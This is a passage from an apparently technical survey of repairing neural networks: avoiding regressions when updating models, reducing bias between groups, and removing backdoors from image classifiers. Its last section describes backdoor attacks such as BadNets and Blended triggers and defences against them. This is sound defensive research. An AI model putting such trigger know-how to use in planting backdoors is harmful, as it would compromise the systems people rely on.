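Across all attempts, including those that ruined the network, model-level repair therefore broke at least 2.9% of test images on average. The published figure of 1.94% excludes the ruined networks, on the assumption that an engineer would discard them.

### NeuRecover

Tokui and colleagues designed NeuRecover to avoid regressions. It uses checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. If an earlier checkpoint classified an image correctly and the final network does not, the mistake should be relatively easy to undo.

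1. Compare the final network with the checkpoint from one pass earlier. Collect the images that went from right to wrong (regressed) and those that went from wrong to right (improved).
2. For each weight in the fully connected layers, measure how much it changed between the two checkpoints. Also measure its gradient loss and forward impact, the two scores that Arachne uses, on both groups of images.
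3. Select weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the regressed images, but leave out those that strongly affect the improved ones.
4. Search for new values by particle swarm optimisation. The search protects the correctly classified images with the largest loss, since these are the closest to being misclassified.

With D for the weights that changed most, and G and F for those with the highest gradient loss and forward impact, the third step selects

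W = (G_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ D) \ (G_imp ∩ F_imp)

Suppose G_reg contains weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, F_reg contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and D contains 2, 3 and 6. Weights 2 and 3 are in all three sets. If weight 3 is also in both G_imp and F_imp, NeuRecover changes only weight 2.

Tokui and colleagues tested the method on nine networks, one for each pairing of three architectures with three image datasets. The table averages their results for networks trained for ten passes over the training data.

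| Method | Repair rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 11.1% | 3.8% | −0.6 points |
| Arachne | 13.6% | 12.4% | −5.3 points |
| Retraining | 29.1% | 4.5% | +1.4 points |

Retraining was the better choice for general repair. It fixed more errors than NeuRecover on all nine networks and also broke fewer correct answers on three of them.

NeuRecover had a clearer advantage when the goal was to correct one confusion, such as cats misclassified as dogs. Over six networks, it broke an average of 0.9% of correct answers, compared with 5.7% for retraining, but it fixed only 5.9% of the targeted errors, compared with 18.3%. Retraining started from the untrained network, so some of its regressions probably came from random differences between training runs. Fine-tuning the existing network might have caused fewer.

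NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne seems to come more from its scoring formula than from its use of training history. When Tokui and colleagues stopped excluding weights that affected improved images, the average break rate rose from 3.8% to 5.4%. When they kept the history but used Arachne's scoring formula, it rose to 15.6%. Arachne's formula uses the number of images fixed and preserved, whereas NeuRecover's uses the share of each group, so the sizes of the groups affect its search less.

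The 16-method study found the opposite ranking. On the three datasets where NeuRecover worked, its average negative flip rate was 1.24%, compared with 0.44% for Arachne. The two studies probably tested different versions of Arachne. Tokui and colleagues built one that chose weights using only the failing images, while the version You and colleagues describe also uses correctly classified images.

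NeuRecover also needs checkpoints that many engineers do not have. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* describes how a team at Fujitsu used a simplified version, NeuRecoverLite, because nobody had recorded the training history. NeuRecoverLite selects weights that affect failing images but not correctly classified ones. The team tried 66 settings on a network that sorts car images into seven classes. Some settings gave a candidate repair a score of zero if it made the network misclassify even one protected image.

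Some settings caused no regressions on images of the fronts and backs of cars, but every setting caused some on images of partly hidden cars. When the team allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, the repairs fixed very few errors, sometimes one or none.

Protecting more images made the results worse. The formula's score rises with the share of protected images that are still classified correctly, so doubling their number from 500 to 1,000 halved the penalty for misclassifying each one. RepTran's scoring has a similar weakness.

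### Training an update to keep old answers

A new random seed causes regressions even in logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers. When Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of these models on the same credit-risk data, the second model was wrong on an average of 5.5% of the examples that the first got right.

One remedy is to add a penalty for regressions to the training objective. Yan and colleagues do this with focal distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a new network to reproduce an old one's outputs, including its mistakes. Focal distillation gives more weight to images that the old network classified correctly:

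loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ [α + β × 1(old model is right)] × ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

z_new and z_old are the new and old networks' class scores, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, matching the old network counts six times as much on images it got right as on images it got wrong.

For two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation, with β = 0, reduced the flip rate to 3.90%. Yan and colleagues did not test a uniformly heavier penalty, so some of the further drop to 2.35% may come from stronger distillation rather than from the penalty's focus on correct answers.

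That experiment is also a weak test, because the new network was no more accurate than the old one, and keeping the old one for every image would have caused no regressions. In *Lightweight Approaches to DNN Regression Error Reduction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest a useful baseline, which is to choose randomly between the old and new models for each image. Using the old ResNet-18 for 63.5% of images would match focal distillation's negative flip rate of 2.35%, with a slightly lower error rate of about 30.26%.

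Focal distillation did better when the update was a real improvement. Without focal distillation, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 reduced the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85% but caused 4.89% negative flips. One version of focal distillation reduced the flips to 2.90%, with an error rate of 26.32%. Random selection with the same flip rate would have an error rate of about 27.6%.

A network can still regress when its training starts from the old weights. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, fine-tuning the old network led to a negative flip rate of 3.28%, compared with 3.98% for training from scratch. When they doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, the rates were 7.96% for fine-tuning and 8.05% for training from scratch.

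New classes cause regressions because they compete with the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a constant k to the scores of all new classes during training. Suppose an image of an old class scores 5 for its own class and 3 for a new one. With k = 4, the new class's score rises to 7 during training, so the network must learn to score the old class higher. Removing k after training leaves the old class with a wider lead.

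On its own, this makes the network worse at recognising the new classes, so Margin Preserving Training also distils from two networks, the old one and a new one trained normally on all the classes. The table compares it with focal distillation and with ELODI, which distils from eight new networks and one old one. The negative flip rate is measured on images of the old classes, and the error rate on images of all classes.

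| Training method | CIFAR-100, negative flips | CIFAR-100, error rate | ImageNet, negative flips | ImageNet, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.04% | 39.12% | 9.15% | 32.88% |
| Focal distillation | 11.94% | 38.79% | 8.09% | 32.69% |
| ELODI | 10.56% | 38.45% | 7.61% | 32.13% |
| Margin Preserving Training | 9.26% | 38.55% | 6.09% | 32.76% |

Margin Preserving Training caused the fewest regressions, though ELODI had slightly lower error rates. Even the best method broke about 6% of old-class predictions on ImageNet.

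Ricci and colleagues also updated a vision transformer by training only its final layer. Ordinary training produced a negative flip rate of 7.08%, and their method reduced this to 3.26%. An update that adds new classes can therefore cause regressions even when it is limited to one layer.

*Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) reports a method based on neurons' responses that lowered the average regression rate from 1.53% to 0.69% on three small image datasets when updates changed only the random seed.

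### Combining the old and new models

If retraining is impractical, an engineer can run the old and new models together and combine their predictions. Averaging their probabilities, known as soft voting, can give the wrong answer if the old model is less accurate but overconfident. Suppose the correct label is "dog". The new model gives "dog" a probability of 0.70, but the old model gives "cat" 0.95. The average favours "cat" by 0.625 to 0.375.

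Li and colleagues correct for this with uncertainty alignment. One version, temperature scaling, divides the old model's class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities:

p_old = softmax(z_old / T)

A larger T makes the old model less confident without changing its preferred class. With T = 4, its probability for "cat" falls from 0.95 to about 0.68, and the average is now 0.51 for "dog" and 0.49 for "cat". The method uses the T that brings the old model's probabilities closest to the new model's on a small set of images. Li et al. use unlabelled images, although You et al. describe the method as needing labels. In two tests, as few as five or eight images were enough to reduce regressions.

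Two other versions need no extra images. They add random noise to the input or switch off random neurons, measure how much each model's probabilities vary, and give less weight to the less stable model.

Across six updates, temperature scaling reduced regressions by an average of 48.1% without lowering accuracy. Adding noise to the input reduced them by 32.7%, and switching off neurons by 29.1%. Switching off neurons lowered accuracy by as much as 2.6 percentage points in one test, although the paper gives a maximum of 1.8%. Plain averaging prevented more regressions but lowered accuracy sharply, in one update from 84.8% to 72.0%.

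Plain averaging may work better after a repair, because the original and repaired networks usually have similar accuracy. Li and colleagues tested two CIFAR-100 networks with accuracies of 76.8% and 78.4%. Averaging them reduced the negative flip rate from 7.64% to 2.10% and raised accuracy to 80.3%. The benefit would probably be smaller for a repaired network, since it shares most of the original's weights and mistakes.

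You et al. applied two voting methods and three forms of uncertainty alignment to five repaired networks, one for each dataset. They found similar trends across the five and present the UTKFace network repaired with Apricot as an example. Combining that repaired network with the original reduced regressions, bias and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, while accuracy remained fairly high. But the original network's wrong answer can override the repaired network's correct one, so an engineer should check how many corrections remain after the two are combined.

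You et al. object that these methods treat the symptoms of a bad repair and not its causes. The repaired network still contains its new faults. This matters less to someone who only needs to release an update without disrupting users, especially if the second network takes little compute to run.

*RegTrieve* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a larger system that answers spoken questions, using retrieval to help combine old and new models. It reports fewer regressions in the system as a whole, with almost no loss of accuracy.

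Another possibility is to send only risky inputs to the old model, but this requires a way to recognise them. Yan and colleagues found that uncertainty did not clearly separate negative flips from other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines more signals in language models, including confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs, and reports that none predicts regressions in every setting. An engineer would therefore have to test a signal on the particular update before relying on it.

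## Correcting bias between groups

A method that corrects wrong predictions can widen or narrow the gap in error rates between groups as a side effect, because its objective does not include the groups. The bias results in the 16-method study are side effects of this kind. Other methods are designed to reduce the gap itself, and on CIFAR10S they left much less bias than any of the 16.

### Side effects of repairs aimed at accuracy

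You et al. measured bias with AAOD, which is zero when two groups have the same true and false positive rates. The table gives the percentage by which each method lowered AAOD, so a minus sign means bias increased.

| Method | Level | UTKFace | CIFAR10S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Model | 30.53% | 0.77% |
| Editable Training | Model | Ruined | 1.33% |
| FSGMix | Model | −14.03% | −0.35% |
| DeepRepair | Model | 13.70% | 0.03% |
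| HUDD | Model | 23.76% | −6.99% |
| HybridRepair | Model | 3.47% | 2.04% |
| 3M-DNN | Layer | −44.06% | −0.03% |
| Arachne | Neuron | −11.39% | 0.24% |
| CARE | Neuron | 4.13% | 0.26% |
| NeuRecover | Neuron | 1.49% | No result |
| I-REPAIR | Neuron | −8.91% | 0.92% |
| DISTRREP | Neuron | No result | 2.50% |
| GenMuNN | Neuron | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| INNER | Neuron | 33.66% | 8.23% |

The ranking of the levels depends on the dataset. On UTKFace, model-level methods lowered AAOD by 11.5% on average and neuron-level methods by 3.2%. On CIFAR10S, neuron-level methods lowered it by 2.0%, while model-level methods raised it by 0.5%. INNER, a neuron-level method that moves the features of failing inputs towards normal ones, lowered AAOD the most on both datasets. Without INNER, neuron-level methods raised AAOD on UTKFace by 2.9% on average. On CIFAR10S, INNER also turned correct predictions into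 wrong ones for 9.60% of the test images.

HUDD raised accuracy on CIFAR10S more than any other method but also increased bias the most, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the worst repair for fairness. The increase in bias is surprising, since HUDD retrained the network on images in which colour does not predict the class.

You et al. advise against layer-level methods where fairness matters, because of 3M-DNN's result on UTKFace, but one method is too little evidence for that advice. REASSURE, the only other layer-level method in the experiments, did not run on UTKFace or CIFAR10S. 3M-DNN ran in a restricted form and left AAOD on CIFAR10S almost unchanged. In the significance tests for AAOD, it falls in the bottom group with FSGMix, a retraining method, yet few people would take FSGMix's result as evidence against retraining in general.

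3M-DNN's 44.06% increase in AAOD is also small in absolute terms, from 0.0202 to 0.0291. If the 1,976 test images divide evenly by gender and race, each of the four groups has 494 images, and one extra error in a group can change AAOD by about 0.001. The increase would then correspond to errors on about nine images, and INNER's 33.66% improvement to about seven.

The study's advice is somewhat confusing. It names DISTRREP as the method to avoid in settings like UTKFace, but it has no DISTRREP result on UTKFace, and DISTRREP reduced bias on CIFAR10S.

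### Training the whole model against bias

Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in the 2024 study of fairness in image classifiers, compared 13 methods designed to reduce bias. They used a ResNet-18 throughout and ran every experiment ten times. There were four tasks:

- predicting blond hair on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute
- predicting gender on UTKFace, with age as the sensitive attribute
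- predicting gender on UTKFace, with race as the sensitive attribute
- recognising objects on CIFAR10S, with colour as the sensitive attribute

The simplest method, undersampling, discards training images until every combination of class and group is the same size. In CIFAR10S, each class has 5,000 training images, of which 250 have the less common colouring. Undersampling keeps 250 images of each colouring per class, so colour no longer predicts the class, but the network trains on only 5,000 of the 50,000 images.

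Bias mimicking loses less data. For each class, it prepares a version of the training set in which every other class has the same mix of groups as that class. Domain-independent training keeps all the data and gives the network a separate final classifier for each group, on top of shared features. Adversarial training tries to remove the sensitive attribute from the features by training them so that a second classifier cannot predict an image's group from them.

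The table gives the AAOD of the finished networks for these four methods and two others, FDR and FAAP. FDR retrains only the last layer, and FAAP alters the input images to hide the sensitive attribute without changing the network.

| Method | Weights it can change | CelebA, gender | UTKFace, age | UTKFace, race | CIFAR10S, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | All | 0.041 | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
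| Bias mimicking | All | 0.149 | 0.263 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Domain-independent training | All | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Adversarial training | All | 0.337 | 0.560 | 0.222 | 0.163 |
| FDR | Last layer | 0.068 | 0.171 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| FAAP | None | 0.299 | 0.442 | 0.128 | 0.048 |

No method was best on every task. Domain-independent training ranked first of the 13 methods on two tasks but 11th on UTKFace with age. Undersampling was the most consistent, with one of the three lowest values on every task. Adversarial training had the worst AAOD on three of the four tasks. Yang and colleagues prefer bias mimicking overall because it had the best accuracy on almost every dataset. Their results do not include an ordinarily trained network, so readers can use them to rank the methods but not to tell how much bias each one removed.

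Even so, the figures give a sense of scale for the side effects in the 16-method study. After INNER's improvement on CIFAR10S, the network had an AAOD of 0.293, while the 13 methods aimed at bias ended between 0.006 at best and 0.163 at worst. The comparison is rough because the two studies split the data differently and their networks had different starting points, but the gap is very large. On UTKFace with race, the network of You and colleagues started at 0.020, about as low as the better methods reached here. It had little bias to repair, which is one reason the percentages on that dataset vary so widely.

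Yang and colleagues also conclude that methods that change the training data or the training process beat post-processing. But all three of their post-processing methods alter the input images, so this finding is not evidence against changing a few neurons after training.

### Retraining only the last layer

FDR (Fair Deep Feature Reweighting) fine-tunes the last layer of a trained network with a loss that includes a measure of fairness, and gives some training examples more weight than others. It had the second-lowest AAOD of the 13 methods on CelebA and on UTKFace with age, the fourth-lowest on CIFAR10S and the eighth-lowest on UTKFace with race. Since FDR is a layer-level method, these results are a better guide to what layer-level repair can do for fairness than 3M-DNN's accidental effect on it. Yang and colleagues report that FDR significantly reduces accuracy.

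Whether retraining the last layer can correct a bias depends on how the earlier layers represent the features. Suppose the layer before the last produces one value for an object's shape, s, and another for its colour, c, and the network's score for "ship" is s + c. Retraining the last layer can reduce the weight on c to zero, so that the score depends on shape alone. But if an earlier layer has added s and c into a single value, no weight in the last layer can separate them. The engineer would have to change the earlier layer, or accept a less accurate classifier that makes little use of the mixed value.

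Last-layer retraining also doesn't always save time, because it can use many more passes over the data. On CelebA, one pass took FDR 2.2 seconds and every other method at least 81. But FDR used 1,000 passes, which took about 37 minutes, while oversampling, which duplicates images from the smaller groups, needed four passes and about 39 minutes. On UTKFace with race, FDR took 20 minutes and oversampling just over two.

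### Tools that search for unfair neurons

FairNeuron, RUNNER and FairFLRep all begin by looking for the neurons or weights behind the bias, and their developers present all three as repairs of neurons. Under the definitions used here, only FairFLRep is neuron-level. FairNeuron and RUNNER diagnose bias at the level of the neuron, but they are model-level methods because they then retrain the network in a way that can change every weight.

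*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) looks for rarely used paths through the network. For each training example, it works backwards from the output and keeps the connections that contribute most, which form a path. It then counts how many examples use each path. In the paper's illustration, 40 examples use four paths, with counts of 25, 10, 3 and 2. The threshold is 30% of the largest count, or 7.5, so the last two paths and the five examples that use them count as biased. FairNeuron retrains the network on these five examples with dropout, which switches off neurons at random so that the network must draw on more features, and trains normally on the other 35.

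This diagnosis does not refer to gender, race or any other sensitive attribute. It assumes that a rare path is biased, but an example may take a rare path simply because the example is unusual.

RUNNER measures the connection with bias directly. It estimates how much the gap between two groups would change if a neuron were removed:

unfairness importance = ( ∂Gap / ∂w × w )²

Gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs, and w is the neuron's weight. Removing the neuron sets w to zero, so the gap changes by roughly the gradient times w. A neuron with a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.04. RUNNER selects the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and retrains the network with the loss

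ordinary loss + λ × Σ | average activation for group 0 − average activation for group 1 |

where the sum covers the selected neurons. Retraining can make other neurons unfair, so RUNNER repeats the diagnosis as it goes.

The results use two measures of fairness that can conflict. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of each group that receive a positive prediction. The equalised odds gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates, so it is twice the average absolute odds difference (AAOD). If 60% of one group and 30% of another repay their loans, a perfect predictor has an equalised odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.30.

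Gao and colleagues report that FairNeuron cut the demographic parity gap from 0.341 to 0.013 and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 79.9% on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Ethical Adversaries, the most accurate whole-model method in their comparison, reached a gap of 0.095 and an accuracy of 75.9%. On a small dataset of German credit records, FairNeuron barely changed the gap, from 0.048 to 0.047.

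In *RUNNER*, Li, Cao and colleagues reran FairNeuron and found almost no benefit. On COMPAS, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.174 to 0.190, and accuracy was 65.8%. The table shows the equalised odds gaps they measured for FairNeuron, RUNNER and two whole-model baselines. Adult contains census records, Credit loan records, and LSAC law school records.

| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Oversampling | Adversarial training | FairNeuron | RUNNER |
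|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 0.096 | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.138 | 0.082 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.348 | 0.156 | 0.057 | 0.353 | 0.046 |
| Credit, credit risk | 0.343 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.442 | 0.179 |
| LSAC, passing the bar | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 0.496 | 0.056 | 0.134 | 0.513 | 0.050 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | 0.219 | 0.089 | 0.097 | 0.269 | 0.078 |

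In tests by Li and colleagues, FairNeuron increased the gap between groups on all six tasks. They were testing a competitor to their own tool and prepared the data differently from FairNeuron's developers, so their failure to reproduce the published gains is not conclusive. Still, an engineer should test FairNeuron before relying on the published figures.

RUNNER has the smallest gap in every row, but its lead over the next best column is always smaller than the variation between runs that Li and colleagues report. On CelebA, oversampling achieved nearly all of RUNNER's improvement in predicting attractiveness without diagnosing neurons. On LSAC, RUNNER lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 67.1% to remove a gap that was already tiny.

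RUNNER did better on demographic parity, for which Li and colleagues trained separate networks. On COMPAS, its gap was 0.006, compared with 0.029 for reweighing, which gives underrepresented examples more influence on the loss. For attractiveness on CelebA, its gap was 0.215, compared with 0.282 for adversarial training. RUNNER was also much faster than FairNeuron, averaging about 30 seconds on the four sets of records, because its diagnosis needs only gradients.

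*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts Arachne's approach to bias. Like Arachne, it builds on gradient loss and forward impact. It looks for the weights that contribute most to unequal treatment of the groups and changes only those weights to reduce the inequality. The researchers tested it on four image datasets and four sets of records. They report that it consistently improved fairness more than existing methods such as Arachne while preserving accuracy, and that it ran faster. Removing the fairness objective from either the search for weights or the repair made the results worse.

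Arachne aims at accuracy, so beating it supports targeting fairness in a neuron-level repair. The comparison gives little evidence about whether such a repair would beat undersampling or retraining the last layer.

### Whether bias sits in a few neurons

Repairing individual neurons makes sense only if a small set of neurons causes most of the bias. Gao and colleagues argue that this must be the case because a network that relied on biased features throughout would be inaccurate. However, colour is a good guide to the class in the CIFAR10S training images, so a network could rely on colour throughout and still score well on data with the same bias.

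The rare paths that Gao and colleagues consider biased may reflect oddities of individual examples more than a shared prejudice. In one of their experiments, 47 examples used the most common path, and most of the other paths had about one example each. Still, by the researchers' own figures, the diagnosis found something useful. The demographic parity gap on COMPAS was 0.013 when they gave the special retraining to the examples FairNeuron chose, and 0.325 when they gave it to randomly chosen examples.

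Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence, but their results differ between datasets. They ranked the neurons in each layer by unfairness importance and measured how differently each neuron responded to the two groups. On Adult, the average difference was 0.076 for the top fifth of neurons, 0.070 for the second fifth, 0.050 for the fourth and 0.001 for the last, so only the last fifth was close to neutral. On CelebA, most of the difference was in the top fifth.

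The number of neurons that RUNNER needed to repair fits this contrast. On Adult, the demographic parity gap was 0.053 when RUNNER selected 5% of the neurons and 0.023 when it selected 50%. On CelebA, selecting 5% gave the smallest gap, 0.189, compared with 0.215 for 50%, although that difference is within the variation between runs.

The CelebA result supports neuron-level repair less strongly than it appears to. When Li and colleagues switched off the lower-ranked 80% of neurons, a fifth at a time, the network's predictions hardly changed. The top fifth is therefore responsible for most of the classification as well as most of the bias, so a repair that corrects the bias could easily damage classification.

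The SHARPEN experiments also suggest that bias is more spread out across neurons than other faults, since repairing random neurons reduced bias noticeably but hardly affected backdoors. Repairing the highest-scoring neurons still reduced bias far more, so some neurons clearly matter more than others.

The failure of adversarial training supports the view that bias is spread across the whole representation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to redundant encoding, in which other features carry the same information as the one that training has removed. A bank's model that is not given an applicant's gender may still infer it from the occupation "nurse". Openja and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a network can identify a person's gender from an image of the retina, which people cannot do.

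These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between representing a person's group and using that information to make a decision. A network may represent race or colour in thousands of neurons, while its decision depends on that information through only a few weights. FDR's results are consistent with this, because it reduced bias by changing how the last layer used the features, without changing the features themselves. Such a narrow repair leaves the group information in the network, so later training could bring the bias back.

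### When reducing one risk raises another

A repair aimed at bias can have side effects. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined 32 language models that developers had trained or edited to reduce one risk (unsafe answers, bias or leaks of private data) and measured how the other risks changed. The change was statistically significant in 128 of 166 comparisons (77.1%). Risk increased in 83 of these and decreased in 45.

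Defences against bias were particularly likely to worsen privacy. In the tests that Meng and colleagues set up themselves, these defences increased a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons and reduced it in two. Privacy defences had a more even effect on bias, increasing it in five of 15 comparisons and reducing it in six.

A statistically significant effect here can be small. Meng and colleagues ran each model five times on the same prompts, so their tests mainly measure randomness in the answers, and one of the increases they count as significant is only 3.75%. Fine-tuning in general also causes some of the harm. One defence against bias raised a model's compliance with misuse requests by 56.3%, while the same amount of training on school mathematics problems raised it by 19.9%.

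To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues examined individual neurons in seven cases. They found neurons with opposite effects on two risks, so changing their activity to lower one risk raised the other. When they restored these neurons' original activity in the defended model, part of the unwanted increase disappeared. The neurons are therefore a plausible route for the side effect, but not the only one, since part of the increase remained.

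They then repeated the training in five cases with the weights of these neurons frozen. The defence still met its original target, and freezing offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk. A figure above 100% means the other risk ended lower than before the defence. NeuRecover similarly protects an image classifier by leaving weights that affect recently improved images out of the repair. In both cases, the search for important neurons helps to decide what a repair should leave unchanged, which is useful even when the fault is too widespread to correct in a few neurons.

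## Removing backdoors

Backdoors are the strongest case for local repair. An attacker has added a rule that the network does not need for its ordinary work, so in principle a defender can remove it and leave the rest alone. The experiments on CARE and SHARPEN are consistent with this, because changing well-chosen neurons removed backdoors, while changing random ones hardly affected them. The 16-method study by You and colleagues did not include backdoors, so the evidence comes from other comparisons, mostly from 2024.

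Researchers can also measure success clearly, by the backdoor success rate and accuracy on clean images. A defender usually has no triggered images and so cannot measure the backdoor success rate. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* that the defender can adjust a defence's settings only by watching clean accuracy. A defence that needs careful tuning may therefore fail in use even if it does well in a paper.

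A low backdoor success rate does not mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly. A stop sign with a sticker on it may no longer pass for a speed limit but still be mistaken for some other sign. Dunnett and colleagues therefore measure recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label, and report

recovery difference = (accuracy before repair − recovery accuracy after repair) / accuracy before repair

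If a network was 90% accurate and now classifies 60% of triggered images correctly, the relative drop is 33%, even if it assigns none of the others to the attacker's class. Developers checked this for only one of the 18 defences surveyed.

### Retraining the whole network

The simplest defence is to fine-tune every weight on a small set of clean images to try to make the network forget the trigger. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues, tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with eight kinds of backdoor, using 5% of the training images. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of BadNets, which stamps a small patch on the image, from 95.0% to 1.5%, but cut that of Blended, which overlays a faint picture on the entire image, only from 99.9% to 96.1%. Fine-tuning mostly either worked or failed, so although the success rate after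 fine-tuning averaged 34.8% over the eight attacks, no single result was near that figure.

It can fail because clean images never contain the trigger, so the training loss gives the network no reason to unlearn it. Dunnett and colleagues describe several methods that supply a reason:

- i-BAU looks for one small change δ to the images that causes as many errors as possible, then trains the network to resist it. It minimises, over the weights θ, the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ). The change δ stands in for the unknown trigger.
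- SAU looks for a separate change to each image, and prefers changes that push the original network and the partly repaired one towards the same wrong class. Triggers tend to have this effect, and ordinary adversarial changes tend not to.
- FT-SAM disturbs the weights instead of the images. It minimises the maximum over ξ of L(θ + ξ), where ξ is a limited change to the weights. Its developers argue that plain fine-tuning settles close to where it started, with the backdoor intact.
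- NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. If fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor from the copy, it is unclear why the original should lose it.

### Editing one layer

Usman and colleagues found that NNrepair weakened an MNIST backdoor far more when it repaired the last layer than when it repaired an earlier one. A newer method, which Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, chooses which layer to edit for each fault. It takes one triggered image and a clean version of the same image, and edits the layer so that it responds to the triggered image as it does to the clean one.

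They treat a layer as a memory that turns an input feature k into an output v = Wk. If k* is the feature that the triggered image produces and v* is the output for the clean image, the edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C records how the layer's usual input features vary together, and the method chooses the vector Λ to bring the output for k* close to v*. For any other feature k, the output changes by Λ × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k). Suppose C is the identity matrix and k* is (0, 1). The feature (1, 0) then gives the same output as before, while (0.8, 0.6) receives 60% of the correction. The edit does little damage if ordinary images rarely produce features like the trigger's.

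To choose the layer, the method gradually blends the triggered image into the clean one and adds up how much each internal feature contributes to the change in the prediction. These contributions sum to the same total in every layer, so the sum doesn't show which layer to edit. The method therefore combines the contributions with the direction of the possible edit, C⁻¹k*, to score each layer, and edits the layer with the highest score. It then scores all the layers again and repeats the process until the predictions for the two images agree or accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

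The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks with a Blended backdoor. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.94% (93.67%) | 87.24% (69.05%) |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 73.07% (90.83%) | 79.91% (65.95%) |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 13.22% (91.58%) | 21.86% (68.42%) |
| Edit to the final layer | 1 | 2.57% (92.93%) | 3.01% (67.87%) |
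| Edit to the chosen layer | 1 | 1.34% (93.65%) | 1.61% (66.77%) |
| Edit to the chosen layer | 20 | 0.26% (93.61%) | 0.12% (68.84%) |

According to the supplement to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, the fine-tuning changed only the last convolutional layer, so this is not a comparison of layer-level with model-level repair. Most of the improvement comes from replacing gradient descent on clean images with an edit that uses the triggered image. With one image, choosing which layer to edit lowered the attack's success rate by only a further 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy by about a point. With a different trigger picture, choosing the layer had a larger effect, lowering the ImageNet success rate from 15.24% to 6.15%.

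The method chose its layers well. In a test on 12 networks, reported in the supplement, the researchers edited each layer separately to find the best one. The recall rates imply that the method's first choice was the best layer in nine networks, and that the best layer was always among its first five choices. The best layer also differed between datasets, which is a good argument against always editing the last one.

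The method's main limit is that the defender needs an image containing the trigger, and so must already have detected the attack. Yang and colleagues tested it only against the Blended attack. It may be more useful for removing accidental shortcuts, because examples of these are easier to find. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions, and a network was 26 points more accurate on benign images with a patch than on those without. Edits based on ten images cleaned by hand cut the gap to 1.5 points.

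### Pruning neurons or limiting their activity

Pruning defences switch off the neurons or filters that seem to carry the backdoor. In adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the defender disturbs the weights to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. A backdoored network makes more errors under this treatment than a clean one, and the errors lean towards the attacker's class, so the method assumes that the most sensitive filters belong to the backdoor. It gives each filter a mask value m between 0 and 1 and looks for the masks that minimise

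λ × (loss of the masked network) + (1 − λ) × (worst loss of the masked network when its weights shift by up to ε)

The method then removes filters with low values of m. Dunnett and colleagues used λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, so the disturbance could change a weight by up to 40%.

CLP needs no data. For each filter, it calculates an upper limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, and it prunes filters whose limit is unusually high for their layer. Dunnett and colleagues note a weakness in the evidence for CLP. Most filters respond to the trigger at least a little, and they do not fall into separate clean and malicious groups.

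If a neuron serves both the ordinary task and the backdoor, pruning has no good option. Removing the neuron lowers accuracy, and keeping it preserves the backdoor. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *UNIT*, avoid this choice by limiting how active each neuron can be, since triggered images tend to produce much higher activity in the neurons that matter:

new activation = min(old activation, β)

Every neuron has its own limit β, which starts at its mean activation on clean images plus four standard deviations. A neuron with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 starts with a limit of 1.8, so a trigger that would have driven its activation to 5 can raise it only to 1.8. UNIT then tightens all the limits together over about 50 steps. It increases the pressure to tighten while accuracy on held-out clean images stays within 2 points of the original, and reduces it when accuracy drops further.

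Setting a separate limit for each neuron, as UNIT does, preserved much more accuracy than applying one rule to all neurons. Against the DFST attack, a single rule (the mean plus 1.5 standard deviations) cut the attack's success rate to 4% but also cut accuracy to 40%. UNIT cut the success rate to 4.0% with an accuracy of 91.6%. Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, UNIT lowered the average success rate from 98.4% to 3.2%, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. The hardest attack, which its designers built to resist defences, still succeeded 15% of the time.

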